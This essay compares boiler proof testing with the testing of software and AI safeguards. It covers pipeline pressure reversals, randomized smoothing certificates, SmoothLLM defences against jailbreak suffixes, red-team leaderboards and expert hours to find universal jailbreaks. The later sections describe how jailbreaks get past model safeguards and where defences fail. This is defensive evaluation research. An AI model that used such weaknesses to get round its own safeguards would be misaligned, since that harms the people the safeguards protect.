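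The experts at the Brockton inquest may have overstated their case. The boiler had apparently stood idle from its inspection in December until the day before it exploded, so the crack had little time to grow. If the crack was already almost deep enough in December to burst the boiler at working pressure, a test at 1.5 times that pressure would very probably have broken the seam. The Locomotive describes a thorough internal inspection that month but no pressure test. The experts may have meant that no test could reveal the crack without breaking the boiler.

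### Boilers that passed and then burst at a lower pressure

Some boilers burst soon after passing a test, at much lower pressure than the test had applied. *Steam*, an 1889 catalogue from the boilermaker Babcock & Wilcox, attributed most of these explosions to unequal expansion caused by uneven heating. The company argued that a boiler that holds 100 psi one week cannot burst at 50 psi the next unless it has suddenly lost strength. Corrosion is too slow, and the company knew of no natural cause except unequal expansion that could weaken a boiler so fast. This expansion strains a boiler most while the crew is raising steam, which is when many boilers exploded.

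Fracture mechanics supports the explanation but not all of the reasoning. A boiler can burst at a lower pressure without having lost any strength, because heat can add stress that the pressure gauge doesn't measure. Steel held at a fixed length gains about 190 psi of stress for each degree Fahrenheit its temperature changes. In the 42-inch boiler from the earlier examples, a cold test at 100 psi puts 8,400 psi of stress in the wall, and operating at 50 psi puts 4,200 psi. If one strip of the shell stayed 22°F cooler than the metal around it, and the hotter metal stretched it without giving at all, the strip would be under about as much stress at 50 psi as it was in the test. A real boiler gives a little, so the temperature difference would have to be larger, but a newly lit fire could probably produce it.

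Heat could also have enlarged a crack, as Babcock & Wilcox supposed. The company had a commercial reason to emphasise this danger, since its catalogue promoted its boilers as safe from such strains. Its claim about "most" of these explosions is hard to judge without a count. Some boilers may have been working at a higher pressure than anyone realised because a valve had stuck and a gauge was faulty. Babcock & Wilcox also overlooked the possibility that the test had caused the damage.

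### How a test can do damage

In pipeline experiments that Kiefner reports, cracks began to tear at 91 per cent of the pressure that would have burst the pipe in one steady rise. Once the pressure was within 5 per cent of that bursting pressure, the crack kept tearing until the pipe failed, even if the testers held the pressure constant. A long hold at the test pressure can therefore break a weak boiler that would survive a brief one.

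*The Benefits and Limitations of Hydrostatic Testing* (Kiefner and Maxey, 2014), a fuller text of the Oil & Gas Journal article, reports that in the experiment with six flaws in one pipe, when the deepest flaw failed, the other five had reached 97, 94, 91, 89 and 87 per cent of their own calculated failure pressures. Photographs showed tearing at the three most heavily loaded. Releasing the pressure does further harm because the crack closes and squeezes the stretched metal at its tip, which uses up some of the metal's capacity to stretch again. The next time the pressure rises, tearing can resume at a lower pressure than before, causing a pressure reversal.

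Kiefner measured how often this happened in a test of 237 miles of pipe. Weak sections kept breaking, and the crew kept raising the pressure again. For 47 of the breaks, he compared the pressure at which the pipe broke with the highest pressure reached before. The pipe broke at a higher pressure in 26 cases, at the same pressure in 2, and at a lower one in 19. The largest reversal was 60 psi, about 3 per cent of the target pressure. Kiefner then fitted a normal distribution to these pressure differences and estimated the chance that a reversal would make a pipe fail at its operating pressure the next time someone filled it.

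| Proof ratio | Kiefner's estimated chance of failure at operating pressure |
|---|---|
| 1.04 | 1 in 18 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 1.18 | 1 in 170 million |
| 1.25 | 1 in 109 trillion |

Only the figure for 1.04 lies within the range of his data. The figure for 1.25 depends on a change 8.5 standard deviations from the average, and 47 observations are too few to show what the distribution looks like that far out. If the same curve applied to all pipelines, the 62 per cent reversal recorded in another test could not have happened. The estimates do show why a small overload makes a poor proof test, because it can worsen a flaw while leaving hardly any margin to absorb the damage. At a proof ratio of 1.1, exceeding the operating pressure by 5 per cent raises the estimated chance from 1 in 2,200 to 1 in 29.

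Failures in service from this cause seem to be rare. *ERW and Flash Weld Seam Failures* (2012) covers 76 failures from hook cracks, a defect found in some welded seams. All but one happened during tests, and the other probably happened in service, after several large pressurisations had extended the crack. Kiefner and Maxey mention a few other service failures in which engineers suspected a reversal but could not prove it. They add that reversals are very unlikely in a test that breaks nothing, and most likely in one where the pipe breaks repeatedly. Most of this evidence comes from Kiefner and his colleagues, and a gas industry foundation paid for part of the 2007 report.

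Barraclough and Gibson had already warned against high proof pressures in 1911, especially for boilers with long service, because two explosions had led them to think these pressures made cracks in lap joints worse. The pipeline experiments make this plausible, since an old boiler is more likely than a new one to contain a crack close to failure. Bowditch also warns today that a badly conducted hydrostatic test can enlarge lap-seam cracks, and that most such tests do not reveal them. He tells owners never to test above 1.5 times the intended working pressure.

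An overload can also do good. Suppose hammering has left 30,000 psi of tension locked into a seam, and the metal yields at 36,000 psi. A test that adds 12,600 psi would bring the total to 42,600, but the metal stretches instead of carrying much more than 36,000. When the pressure comes off, the stress falls by 12,600 to 23,400 psi, so the seam goes into service with less locked-in tension than before. The same yielding blunts the tip of a crack. The surrounding metal then springs back and squeezes the stretched zone, which holds the crack closed under later, smaller loads. This is why fatigue cracks often grow more slowly for a while after an overload.

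Whether the benefit outweighs the damage depends largely on how close the crack is to failure. Squeezing the tip can slow the growth of a small crack, but in a crack that has almost failed it can use up the last of the metal's ductility. The test is unlikely to harm sound metal. Kiefner and Maxey point out that manufacturers deliberately stretch some pipe cold when making it. When Texas Eastern tested 300 miles of pipeline at up to 113 per cent of its specified yield strength, only 100 of the 40,000 lengths of pipe expanded by 1 per cent or more. But an inspector usually tests an old boiler because he does not know whether its metal is sound.

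Repeated tests can reduce failures despite these risks, as shown by a pipeline described in *Effectiveness of Hydrostatic Testing* (Kolovich and Kiefner, 2013). A seam split in service in the pipeline's thirteenth year, and the operator began testing the line at about 1.4 times its maximum operating pressure. These tests broke 27 seams. One section split again a month after passing, and the line split several more times over the next two decades. Kolovich and Kiefner suggest that fatigue or accidental overpressure caused the early failures. The operator kept testing, and after the thirty-fifth year the only rupture in service came from a dent on a seam, although two pinholes also leaked. The last round of tests broke only three seams. Each test had removed some of the weakest seams, but passing a single test had not shown that the line would stay safe for long.

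Hydrostatic testing remains the pipeline industry's most widely accepted way to demonstrate integrity, according to *Hydrostatic Testing Mistakes Can Undermine Pipeline Integrity Verification* (Miller, 2026). Miller adds that reaching the specified pressure is not enough if the measurements are poor or engineers misinterpret them. Miller works for the consultancy that Kiefner's reports came from.

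### What insurers did

A boiler insurer lost money when a boiler exploded, even if the boiler had passed a test. The Hartford company relied mainly on visual inspection. Its president reported the company's work for February 1869 in *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* (Scientific American, 17 April 1869). Inspectors had examined 332 boilers, 84 of them internally, and had pressure-tested 18, or about one in twenty.

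The inspectors found 226 defects and classed 26 as dangerous. The defects included 45 cases of scale, 22 overloaded safety valves and 14 faulty pressure gauges. A boiler with any of these faults can still hold cold water under pressure, but each fault can lead to an explosion once the boiler is in use. The inspectors condemned four boilers as beyond repair.

Corrosion had thinned one boiler's plates from the inside so much that an inspector's hammer broke through. The company said it had found many similar cases in places where an annual inspection was mandatory, and it blamed state and municipal laws that required only the hydraulic test. A plate too weak for a hammer can survive an overload if the thin patch is small, because the thicker plate around it carries much of the load. Kolovich and Kiefner describe the same effect in pipelines, where a short flaw can penetrate most of the wall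 and still survive a test. Some of these flaws have leaked almost as soon as the pipe went back into service.

Hartford sold inspections, so it had an interest in criticising a law that let owners do without them. It also gave no figures on how often boilers exploded after passing only the legal test. Its own inspectors could not find everything either, since the company had inspected the boilers at both Rochester and Brockton. An inspector inside the shell could find scale and corrosion that a pressure test would miss, but he could not see between two riveted plates.

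Engineers eventually dealt with the hidden cracks by changing the joint. Barraclough and Gibson recommended never using riveted lap joints in boilers. In a butt joint, the alternative, the plates meet edge to edge and the pull on them stays much closer to one line. For lap-jointed boilers already in use, they advised more frequent internal inspection and attention to any suspicious sign at the seam. According to Bowditch, the ASME code later barred lap-seam boilers more than 20 years old from high-pressure service. Bowditch advises anyone still running one to have the seam X-rayed.

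## Whether software has a strength that overload can reveal

A proof test saves effort because it relies on ordered load, the premise that surviving a higher load implies surviving every lower one. An inspector who has tested a boiler at 150 psi doesn't have to test it at lower pressures. Software testers would like the same to be true of programs, so that success on a hard case would be evidence about all the easier ones.

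### The discontinuity objection

*Evaluation of safety-critical software* (Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan, 1990) contains the classic objection. In most engineered products, a small change in the input produces a small change in behaviour, so engineers can test at a few points and infer what happens in between. A program may do something entirely different when one digit of its input changes, so engineers can't infer from its success on one input that it will succeed on another, however similar or easy the other looks.

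Programs behave like this because they constantly compare values and use the result to choose the next instruction. Two inputs that differ by one digit can make the computer run different pieces of code, perhaps written by different programmers, and there may be a mistake in only one of them.

A program that sells railway tickets might work correctly except that it charges nothing for travel on 17 May. If the railway expects at most 1,000 requests a second, testers could send 5,000 a second for a whole day, all for travel dates in January, and get 432 million correct answers. Dividing the test load by the expected maximum, as a boiler inspector does with pressure, would give the program a proof ratio of 5. A single request for 17 May would still produce a free ticket, even when traffic is low.

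The test did provide evidence about failures that traffic causes, such as running out of memory. Traffic is an ordered load for these failures, so a program that keeps up with 5,000 requests a second will normally keep up with 1,000. The mistake about the date does not depend on the amount of traffic, so heavier traffic would expose it only if someone happened to ask for 17 May.

Testers could instead try every date. A century has about 36,500, which would take seven seconds at the same rate. But if the mistake appears only for one combination of outward and return dates, testers would have to try 1.3 billion combinations, which would take three days. If it also depends on the passenger's date of birth, testing every combination would take about 309 years.

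A proof test needs a scale on which failure, once it begins, continues all the way up. Discontinuity alone does not rule this out. A boiler may hold at 299 psi and burst at 300, and the test still works because every pressure below 300 is safe. Continuity alone is not enough for a proof test, though some programs have it: researchers have proved that small changes in the numbers given to a sorting program make only small changes in its output. A rotating shaft also obeys continuous laws, yet it may shake itself apart if it runs for long at 3,000 revolutions a minute, its resonant speed, and run smoothly at 4,000. Surviving 4,000 is therefore little evidence that it can survive 3,000.

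Language models and image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows, run on neural networks. These networks consist largely of multiplication and addition, which are continuous, but their output can change so steeply that it effectively jumps. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that an attacker can usually change a classifier's answer by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Prompts also lack an obvious scale of difficulty. A model might refuse a forbidden request inside an elaborate story and then answer the same request in a plain sentence with a typing error. A tester who ranked the story as the heavier load could not conclude from the first refusal that the model would also refuse the plain sentence.

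### A method borrowed without its assumption

In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Nancy Leveson compared boilers with programs in her article *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). She wrote that engineers soon learned a lot about steam inside an engine but knew little about how pressure built up in a boiler or why boilers exploded. They added safety valves and fusible plugs, but the number of explosions kept rising. She blamed this partly on the engineers' ignorance of the causes and partly on their unrealistic expectations of owners and operators.

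One of Leveson's software examples bears directly on proof tests, although she does not discuss them. Hardware engineers had long protected equipment by connecting several copies of a component to a circuit that selects the majority output. Software engineers adapted the idea as N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer uses the answer that most versions give. The hardware method was meant for random failures, which rarely affect two copies at once. Programs fail because of design mistakes, and different teams can make mistakes that cause failures on the same inputs.

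Suppose three versions of a program vote on each output, and each version fails on one input in 1,000. If they fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a million. If all three fail on the same inputs, the majority is wrong on one input in 1,000, as often as a single version. Leveson reports that most computerised airliners of the time used this method, although the few studies of it had not tested whether the versions failed independently. Later experiments cast doubt on that assumption. Anyone who reads a passed stress test as if it were a boiler test risks a similar mistake. The boiler test relies on the fact that a boiler that withstands a high pressure should also withstand lower ones, and software may have no such ordering.

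Her remedies relied less on testing. She praised a Canadian nuclear reactor shutdown system whose software had about 6,000 lines of deliberately simple code. Its developers could analyse the code mathematically as well as test it. She thought a British system then under evaluation could not be analysed this way, because it had 100,000 lines of code and several hundred microprocessors.

She also wanted physical safeguards outside the software. The designers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had removed the usual hardware interlocks because they trusted the program, and the machine gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The company eventually added hardware safety devices. Radiation dose is an ordered quantity even if the software's behaviour is not, so a device that cuts the beam at a set dose can work much like a safety valve, whichever mistake in the program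 caused the excess.

### What testing can show without an ordered load

Even when loads can't be ranked from lighter to heavier, testers can treat a passed test as a sample of future use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024, revised June 2025) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that this supports only weak predictions. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the best prediction is an even chance that it will run for another n hours without failing.

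One way to reach that figure is to assume that every failure rate was equally likely before the test. After n hours without failure, the chance of another m is then n ÷ (n + m). If n is 1,000, the chance is 91 per cent for the next 100 hours, 50 per cent for the next 1,000 and 9 per cent for the next 10,000.

Airliners must fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. Testers would have to run the system for roughly a billion hours, or around 115,000 years, to demonstrate that rate. With 1,000 copies running at once, they would still need more than a century.

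Manufacturers get round this by examining how a system works as well as testing it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of assessors who have studied a design and are 95 per cent confident that it contains no faults. If the system then runs for n hours without failure, another 10n are likely, whereas testing alone would give an even chance of another n. Calculating a boiler's bursting pressure similarly gave engineers a reason for confidence that did not come from the overload.

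Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can yet examine AI systems in this way, because training leaves their internal workings too opaque to understand well enough. They regard proposals for AI with guaranteed safety as speculative. A developer who tests a model therefore starts without most of the prior confidence that aircraft makers have, and gets much less from each hour of testing.

Sampling also requires testers to draw their cases at random from the system's real pattern of use. Stress testers deliberately don't do this. Parnas (2011), in slides for a talk on certifying software, described matching actual usage as very difficult. Red-teamers don't attempt it, because they look for the unusual requests most likely to cause trouble. This makes them better at finding faults, but when they find none, the sampling formula doesn't apply, and neither does the boiler inspector's argument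 unless the requests have an order.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting the AI less and surrounding it with simpler systems, or guards, that check what it does. Suppose an agent can make payments, and ordinary software outside the model rejects any payment above $100. Engineers can check that rule completely, and it stops a payment of $5,000 whatever led the agent to propose it. It would still let through a hundred fraudulent payments of $99 unless another rule limited the total. A guard is harder to build when it has to interpret the world. A self-driving car's guard needs to recognise other vehicles, which usually takes AI as well, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layers of varied guards, with the simplest ones outermost.

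### Building a system that has an ordered load

Engineers can sometimes design an AI system so that its load is ordered. The best-known method is randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues used on image classifiers. Two earlier groups had proved weaker guarantees for it, and Cohen and colleagues found the strongest guarantee possible from the information the method uses.

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour in each pixel. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the picture and adds random noise to every number in each copy. It then runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and outputs the most common result. The noise follows a normal distribution, and a larger standard deviation, σ, means stronger noise.

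The load is the distance between the original picture and an altered one, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers that make up the picture. If each number runs from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is enough to move one number across its whole range, or 1,000 numbers by about 3 per cent of the range each.

Suppose the ordinary classifier names a cat in a proportion p of the noisy copies, so that any other answer has at most 1 − p. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier will still answer "cat" for every altered picture closer to the original than

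certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

A normally distributed quantity has probability p of being below its average plus Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The formula works because two nearby pictures have almost the same cloud of noisy copies around them, so the vote changes only gradually between them, even if the ordinary classifier changes its answer abruptly. The value Φ⁻¹(p) cannot fall by more than 1/σ for each unit of distance. With σ = 0.5, it falls by at most 2 per unit, so falling from 2.33 to zero, where the cat has only half the vote, takes a distance of at least 1.16. The table shows the guaranteed vote at distances along the way.

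| Distance from the original picture | Lowest possible share of noisy copies that show "cat" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.25 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 63% |
| 1.16 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 25% |

If changes in service never exceed 0.5, the certified radius of 1.16 is about 2.3 times the highest service load, which resembles a proof ratio. A guarantee at the larger radius also holds at the smaller one, because every picture within 0.5 of the original is also within 1.16 of it. The guarantee covers every change inside the radius, including ones no attacker has thought of.

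An ordinary attack test gives no such ordering, even when it measures the same distance. An attacker may fail with one alteration at a distance of 1 and still succeed with a different one at 0.3. Cohen and colleagues make this point about defences supported only by their survival of known attacks. Stronger attackers later broke many of those defences.

Smoothing uses a kind of overload. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and noise at σ = 0.5 typically moves a copy a distance of about 194, nearly 170 times the certified radius. The noise points in random directions, whereas an attacker chooses the worst one. Under the theorem, success against these large random changes guarantees resistance to deliberate changes smaller than the certified radius.

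Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so testers estimate it. Cohen and colleagues normally used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance that the certificate was wrong. About 99,100 of those copies have to agree to support p = 0.99 with that confidence. Fewer copies give a smaller radius. At σ = 0.5, if all the copies agree, the certified radius is about 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.23 with 1,000 and 1.9 with 100,000.

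On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, certifying one picture took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time. A vote of 100 copies without a certificate took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstains when the vote is too close. An attacker could exploit this, because at a distance of 1 in the table the guaranteed vote is 63 per cent, and a sample of 100 copies would often be too close for the program to answer.

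Noise also makes pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured the cost on ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each distance.

| Distance | Pictures with a correct answer certified to that distance | Pictures with a correct answer when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Engineers had to redesign the classifier to get this guarantee, partly by training it on noisy pictures. Parnas made the general point in his slides that certification cannot be separate from design, because a bad design can make testing impossibly expensive.

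The certificate is narrower than a boiler's test record because it applies to only one picture. It also measures change by a mathematical distance, which can differ greatly from the change in meaning. Shifting a photograph of a cat sideways by a few pixels changes a large share of its numbers, so the shifted version may lie far outside the radius although it shows the same cat. Removing a faint decimal point from a picture of a price might change only one pixel, and the certificate could then guarantee that the answer stays the same when it ought to change.

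A stable answer can also be wrong. If a classifier reads a stop sign as a speed limit in 99 per cent of the noisy copies, that dangerous answer gets the same certified radius of 1.16 as a correct answer with the same share of the vote. Cohen and colleagues count only correct answers in their results, which they can do because people have already labelled the test pictures. In service, the program has the vote but no labels to check it against.

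### Certificates for language models

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) says that the noise used for pictures does not carry over to text because text consists of separate characters and words, and a number such as 0.3 cannot be added to a word. It instead proposes randomized ablation, which removes randomly chosen parts of the text.

The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) has a chapter on another approach, SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each, runs the model on all of them and combines the outputs by a vote. It works best against jailbreaks that attach a suffix, a string of odd-looking characters found by automated search. Changing a few characters often stops such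 a suffix from working, but the model can still understand an ordinary request with misspellings.

SmoothLLM's original certificate assumed that a suffix always fails once at least k of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two small language models, using 500 harmful requests and two methods of attack. The success rate fell steadily as more characters changed, but did not drop to zero. For one combination of model, attack and scrambling method, the curve they fitted was

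attack success = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

On average, therefore, the number of changed characters behaves like an ordered load, because fewer attacks succeed as more characters are changed. The last term means that about 1.3 per cent of attacks would succeed however many characters were changed.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replaced the old assumption with a weaker one, that after k changes an attack has at most a small probability of succeeding. In their worked case, an organisation wants to stop at least 95 per cent of attacks and sets this probability at 5 per cent. The curve then gives k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 at random. At least six of the changes fall in the suffix about 97.8 per cent of the time, so each copy's probability of defeating the attack is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.93. Kumarappan and Mehrotra conclude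 that ten copies are typically enough. Their formula gives ten copies more than a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping the attack.

That figure may be too optimistic, because the 5 per cent is an average over many attacks and the formula applies it to each one. Suppose one suffix in twenty works no matter how SmoothLLM scrambles it, and the other nineteen always fail after six changes. The average is still 5 per cent, but voting over ten copies would not stop the suffixes that always work, so the protection would be about 95 per cent. Anyone who found one of those suffixes could reuse it. Using an average toughness for boiler plate causes the same kind of error, because toughness varies.

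The certificate also rests on stronger assumptions than the one for pictures. Cohen and colleagues assumed nothing about the classifier or the attacker, so they needed up to 100,000 copies. With ten copies, even a unanimous vote supports no more than p = 0.501 at their level of confidence, and the certified radius is practically zero. Kumarappan and Mehrotra can use ten because they assume that future attacks will be as fragile as the ones they measured. They also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the scrambling. They warn that their curves may not hold for other attacks or for models larger than the two they tested, which each have about seven billion weights.

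Processing even ten copies of a prompt takes about ten times as much computation as processing it once, and scrambling a tenth of the characters can spoil the answer to a harmless request. The thesis's requirements for a defence therefore include efficiency and avoiding needless harm to ordinary use, as well as stopping attacks.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a mathematical analysis meant to apply to smoothing defences in general. Its own method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so a company could use it on a model whose weights the company cannot see. The paper reports success against attackers who adapt to the defence, which would remove one of Kumarappan and Mehrotra's restrictions, but its experiments do not cover every attack that someone might invent.

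All certificates that count changed characters or words still have the problem that the count does not track meaning. Adding "not" to an instruction changes four characters, including the space, and reverses its meaning. Rewriting a harmful request in different words may change nearly every character and leave the meaning intact. A guarantee that covers misspelled versions of the original request does not cover such a rewrite, because it falls outside any small radius around the original.

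## Attack effort and volume of use as the load

A developer about to release a language model rarely has anything like a certified radius. It usually has the results of a search in which testers spent a number of hours, or sent a number of requests, trying to defeat the safeguards and recorded what got through. Hours and requests can both be compared with expected use, so either might serve as the load in a proof test. But two premises of the test, coverage and limited service load, are harder to meet for a model than for a boiler, where the water presses on every seam and a safety valve limits the pressure.

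### What a search leaves out

A red team finds only the weaknesses that someone on the team thinks to look for. Even if all of its attacks fail, one it didn't try might still succeed.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, compared the safeguards of four leading models in July 2026. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the testers collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and wrote software to combine them. They ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity.

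| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are good evidence that the last two models resist these attacks better than the first two, but weaker evidence that the last two have no universal jailbreak. If one in 330 randomly assembled attacks worked, 1,000 of them would still all fail about one time in 20, so the test can't rule out that rate. It also provides no information about techniques missing from the collection, and FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the result for the two stronger models as "not a certificate of safety".

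Coverage also depends on which harmful requests the testers try. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised two years of the government institute's tests on more than 30 systems. The institute found that protection could be uneven even within one category of misuse, and that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. A red team that tried only other requests from the same category could have reported strong safeguards.

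Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest narrowing this gap by testing harmful tasks that are especially easy to get help with, perhaps because they closely resemble legitimate work. If the safeguards hold for those tasks, they will probably hold for harder ones in the same category. This would order the requests by difficulty, as a proof test requires, but someone has to show that the chosen tasks are the easiest. Clymer and colleagues would accept experiments or expert judgement as support, and they expect coverage to be difficult where there are many routes to harm.

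### Expert hours

The UK institute's stress tests measure how much work it takes to defeat a model's safeguards. Its experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, which the institute defines as an attack that works across a range of malicious requests. The answers the jailbreak produces must be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The institute reports how much expert time the search took.

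The institute published times for two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes and the second more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. It attributed the progress to extra layers of protection, including new safety training, programs that monitor conversations as they happen, and faster repair of known weaknesses.

| Tester | What was attacked | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
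|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Earlier system, biological misuse | 10 minutes of expert time |
| UK AI Security Institute | Later system, biological misuse | Over 7 hours of expert time |
| FAR.AI | Grok 4.5 | About $58 |
| FAR.AI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | About $278 |
| FAR.AI | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; estimated at over $14,200 |

Most of these figures correspond to a boiler's bursting pressure, because the testers kept going until the safeguards failed. By the time of its report, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Only the last row resembles a proof test, because the load stopped rising before anything broke. FAR.AI estimated in dollars what an attacker would spend searching with its software, so its figures can't be converted into the institute's hours.

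The fortyfold difference is a rough estimate, because the institute gave only one time for each system and finding an attack is partly luck. If the chance of success were the same in every hour, a single 7-hour search would be compatible with an average search time anywhere from about 2 hours to about 280. Luck alone is still unlikely to explain the difference, since two equally strong systems would produce a gap this large in favour of the later one only about once in 43 comparisons.

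The two times also measured different work. The expert found and exploited an already public weakness in the first system, but had to develop a new attack for the second. If someone had published the second attack, the next expert might have needed only minutes, until the developer fixed the weakness.

The time needed to break a model's safeguards for one kind of request is also a poor guide to the time needed for others. *State of Jailbreaks*, by Davies (2025) of the UK institute, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The institute also found that a model's general ability did not reliably predict its resistance. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted. Developers therefore cannot use a model's capability to estimate its resistance in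 the way engineers calculate a boiler's bursting pressure.

### Surviving 1.5 times the hours

Suppose a developer expects a determined attacker to spend 40 hours on its model. A red team works for 60 hours and finds nothing, so the proof ratio is 1.5. Hours are an ordered load for the red team's own search, since a team that has found nothing after 60 hours had also found nothing after 40. But another attacker's 40 hours will be a new search, in which the attacker may try things the red team did not.

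The formula for failure-free running in the previous section, n ÷ (n + m), gives a rough estimate of the chance that attackers will fail after a clean test. It applies if they search in the same way as the red team, with the same unknown chance of success in each hour. If the red team finds nothing in 60 hours, the chance that an attacker who searches for 40 hours also fails is 60 ÷ 100, or 60 per cent. Ten such attackers search for 400 hours between them, and the chance that they all fail is 13 per cent. With 1,000 attackers, it is about 0.15 per cent.

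When a thousand people attack the same hosted model, their efforts add up because they are all searching for weaknesses in the same safeguards, whereas each of a thousand boilers working at 100 psi still bears only 100 psi. The red team's hours therefore need to be compared with the total hours of everyone who might attack, which is much harder to predict than one person's hours.

A better method also makes each hour of attack more productive. In FAR.AI's tests, expert-guided attacks produced universal jailbreaks at 12 times the rate of random ones on Grok and 26 times the rate on Gemini. If an attacker were 12 times as productive as the red team, 40 hours of searching would equal 480 of the team's hours, and the proof ratio for the same model would fall from 1.5 to 0.125. Adaptive attacks, which respond to the defence they meet, have a similar effect. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable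 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports that both models resisted most automated attacks, and that adaptive attacks made up most of those that still got through.

Developers can check that old attacks no longer work. OpenAI retests its models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, and it also ran new automated red-teaming on GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Passing the retest shows that earlier fixes still hold, but it can't show how long someone with a new method would need to jailbreak the model.

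The effort needed to find an attack protects a model only while the attack stays private. Clymer and colleagues point out that the people who discover and share jailbreaks may not want to misuse the model. A novice could then use in minutes an attack that took an expert a day to find. A jailbreak that works for one user of a hosted model will probably work for the others, whereas a crack in one boiler doesn't weaken the boiler next door.

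Expert hours are still useful for comparing models that the same team has attacked in the same way. They also show which safeguards are too weak to matter, since almost anyone can afford an attack that costs $58. But a ratio of 1.5 in hours is much weaker evidence of margin than the same ratio in pressure.

### Counting trials

Volume of use seems easier to measure. Suppose testers send a model 10,000 requests drawn at random from the kind it will receive in service, and none causes a harmful answer. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were 3 in 10,000, the chance of getting through all the trials without a failure would be

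(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05

A higher rate would make a clean result even less likely, so the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no more than about 3 in 10,000. In general, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of clean trials. Over 10 million uses, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce about 3,000 failures.

The last column of the table uses the n ÷ (n + m) formula again, with requests in place of hours.

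| Clean trials | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures that rate allows in 10 million uses | Chance of no failure in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 | 9% |
| 15 million | 1 in 5 million | 2 | 60% |
| 190 million | 1 in 63 million | 0.16 | 95% |

Fifteen million trials without a failure are 1.5 times the volume of use, but that result still allows for about two failures in use. A boiler tested at a higher pressure has already withstood the lower pressure it operates at, but the model's next requests are untested, and any of them might be the first to fail.

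Two failures in 10 million replies would be an excellent record if they were rude remarks, but might not be if they were usable instructions for a weapon. The volume could also be much larger. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) says that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while models in service handle billions a day. At 1 billion uses a day, the failure rate that 10,000 clean trials leave open would allow 300,000 failures daily.

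Tests with deliberate attacks usually find failures. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models exposed more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. That rate can't be used to estimate how many failures ordinary use will produce, because most users are not attacking the model.

### Forecasting from the tail

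Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to learn more from each trial. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can fail on one attempt and succeed on another. They therefore measured the probability that a request would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. Similarly, a boiler inspector learns more by measuring how far a plate bulges than by noting only that it did not burst.

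They call this the elicitation probability, p. For one specific harmful sentence, they could calculate p directly from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word. For any useful answer, however worded, they had to ask the same question many times and count how often the model gave one. Most requests had a tiny p, but the risk comes mainly from the few with the highest. A larger number of requests is likely to include some with a higher p than any in the test.

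The method forecasts how bad the worst request will be. It first turns each probability into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

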